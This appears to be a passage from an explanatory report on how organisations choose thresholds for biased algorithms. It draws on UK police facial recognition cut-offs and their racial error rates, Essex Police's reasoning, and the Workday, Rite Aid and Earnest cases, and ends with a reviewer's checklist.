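| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

(A false match is a search for someone who is not in the collection that still returns a photo above the cut-off.)

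The people at risk from a false match are those whose custody photos the search returns, because police may treat them as suspects. Most of them belong to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture.

Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, which is correct at a cut-off of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. But the 82 white women in the test account for only about 800 searches, so 0.1% is roughly one false match, and another test could easily give a ratio of 50 or 200. At a cut-off of 0.70, the ratio falls to about five because the rate for white women rises to 14.9%. Judged by the ratio alone, the system would seem fairer at the lower cut-off, even though the gap grows from 10 to 57 percentage points.

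Raising the cut-off to 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a racial gap in missed matches. The software then finds the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers.

The laboratory offered three ways for a system to count as equitable, rather than proposing a disparity limit: performance doesn't vary between groups, the variation isn't statistically significant, or the variation has no real consequences for the people affected. These criteria can conflict. At a setting of 0.85, the variation in false matches was not statistically significant in a test of this size, but Black women still had a false match in 1.2% of searches and white women had none. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who turns up in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

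### Why police chiefs raised it and then lowered it

The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the findings in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias.

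The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that the system was producing fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. In its documents, the council acknowledges that the higher cut-off reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off the police now use.

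At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share returning a possible match means about 10,500 fewer searches for officers to follow up. That figure includes both correct and incorrect matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2% of correct identifications and removed over 90% of false ones. If real searches followed the same pattern, most of the lost leads would have been incorrect matches.

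Results from the volunteers' photos may not hold for security camera images. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well lit, whereas a frame from a security camera can be blurred or taken from above. The right person's photo then gets a lower score, and a higher cut-off may exclude it. The council could have settled this by sampling the lost matches and counting how many led to a confirmed identification for each ethnic group. The reported reason shows that officers had fewer matches to follow up, but without that count it doesn't show that they caught fewer offenders.

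Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding rights and was unlikely to succeed in court. The police have a better argument if the lower cut-off helps to solve serious crimes, but they would need evidence that it does.

The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigating officer to check every possible match manually. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, which is some reassurance, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. After *Bridges*, human checks are unlikely to be enough by themselves. The police had tested the software, which puts them in a stronger position than South Wales Police was, but they also knew about the bias when they lowered the cut-off, which puts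 them in a weaker one.

### What the regulators said

The regulators mostly complained that nobody had told them about the bias. The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, 21 months after seeing the draft. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the next day, a deputy commissioner said that the regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. She called this disappointing and asked for "urgent clarity". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said that oversight depends on timely publication of research. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing for the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, described "a concerning in-built bias".

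None of them said what gap would have been acceptable. The Home Office avoided the question by buying a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

In August 2026 the ICO reported on audits of five police forces. The audits made 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy and bias, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, published in November 2026, promises legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body may eventually have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

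### Essex Police's 55

Essex Police has published a fuller explanation for its live facial recognition cut-off. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes two independent studies of the software, by the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. Both found that it recognised Black men on the watchlist more reliably than anyone else, though the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study.

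The force received the Cambridge study first and stopped using the system while it waited for the other study. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the pause came before the regulator's audit. The force then consulted its supplier, a local data ethics committee and the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor. The committee told the force not to give more weight to the report it preferred.

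Taylor advised against setting the cut-off below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the police would miss dangerous offenders. He thought lowering it from 55 to 51 was not necessarily worth it, since this would gain 1.7% in identifications but add 0.23% to false alarms. Essex settled on 55, where the laboratory had found no significant difference between groups in either kind of error.

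This is much better than an undisclosed number, because a reader can see the alternatives, the people consulted and the trade-off, and can find the weak points. Essex doesn't explain what the 0.23% is a percentage of. If it means faces scanned, the change would add 2.3 false alerts per 1,000, while the national requirement is fewer than one per 1,000 in total. Taylor gives a reason for not going higher, but no figure for the offenders the police would miss. The force treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of equal treatment, although one of its two studies did find a significant difference.

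Another police force could copy Essex's method but not its threshold of 55, because similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable. The laboratory's earlier test of different software found a different range of risky thresholds. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that significantly more Black people than others had false matches in that test once the cut-off fell to 0.58. A software update can also make a threshold out of date. Essex's supplier says it has improved its algorithm since the studies, so the force needs to check that 55 still has the same effect.

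### Workday and two settlements

US cases about algorithms have so far depended on who is responsible and whether anyone tested the system. The most prominent is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday makes software that many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after employers that used the software rejected him more than 100 times. He is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression, and he alleged disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

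In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it acts as an agent for employers that delegate screening to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

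Neither ruling depended on a bias test or a comparison of selection rates. At such an early stage, Mobley needed only a plausible claim, and the number and timing of his rejections helped to support it. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Statistics will matter if the court considers whether the software selects older applicants less often. The parties would then have to argue about which employers, jobs and applicants to count.

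Neither the Uniform Guidelines nor Local Law 144 requires an impact ratio by age. A company with a full set of audits might therefore have years of figures on sex and race but none by age to help it answer an age discrimination claim.

Regulators have also acted against companies that did not test. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted innocent customers. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of never checking the system's accuracy before using it, and cited higher false positive rates in mainly Black and Asian areas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the resulting five-year ban on using the technology in stores. The FTC has since given up disparate impact claims, but a failure to test can still be an unfair business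 practice.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who accused it of failing to test its lending models for disparate impact. One of those models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement requires the company to test its models and keep written policies. As in New York, the state specified a process but not how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

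### What a reviewer asks

None of these rulings or settlements depended on documented stakeholder deliberation. Essex consulted an ethics committee, but no court has examined its choice. Amsterdam ended Smart Check because of the pilot results, not residents' advice. A record of deliberation may well help an organisation in court, particularly under the equality duty, but there is no court decision to cite in support.

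Courts have examined the reasons for a number more closely in disputes over decision cut-offs for exams and fitness tests, as in *Guardians* and *Lanning*. The police chose the database cut-off for the number of results it produced, much as New York in *Guardians* had picked the exam score that filled its vacancies.

The table below lists questions suggested by the cases, roughly in the order a reviewer would ask them. The last column shows how the hypothetical employer would do on each.

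| Question | An answer that failed or looks weak | The hypothetical employer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did you test for a gap before you relied on the system? | South Wales Police had not, and its supplier kept the training data secret. | Weak. It first calculated a ratio after the tool had screened 1,600 people. |
| Does your figure describe the decision that people face? | A New York audit can compare scores at the median when the employer selects far fewer than half. | Good. It uses selection rates at the real cut-off. |
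| Why this number? | The police and the Home Office will not disclose the database cut-off. | Fair. It has a panel's reasons, including an assumption about reapplying that it has not checked. |
| What did you give up, and how do you know? | Police chiefs counted lost leads without showing how many were correct. | Fair. It counted the interviews that women would lose at each limit, but not the effect on the quality of its hires. |
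| What did you do when the result was bad? | The police council raised the cut-off and reversed itself a month later. | Unfinished. It has opened an investigation and has to log what it finds. |
| What catches the remaining errors? | "An officer checks every match" did not satisfy the court in *Bridges*. | Fair. A recruiter reviews every rejection during the investigation, but nobody counts how many the recruiter overturns. |
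| Whom did you tell? | The ICO learned of the database bias 20 months after the Home Office. | Good, if it sent the record to an outside auditor when the panel finished. |

The employer can still improve most of these answers, but not the first one for the 1,600 people it has already screened. It could have run the tool on an earlier year's applications before using it on anyone, which would have taken a few days. It should finish testing the revised tool this way before the next round opens.
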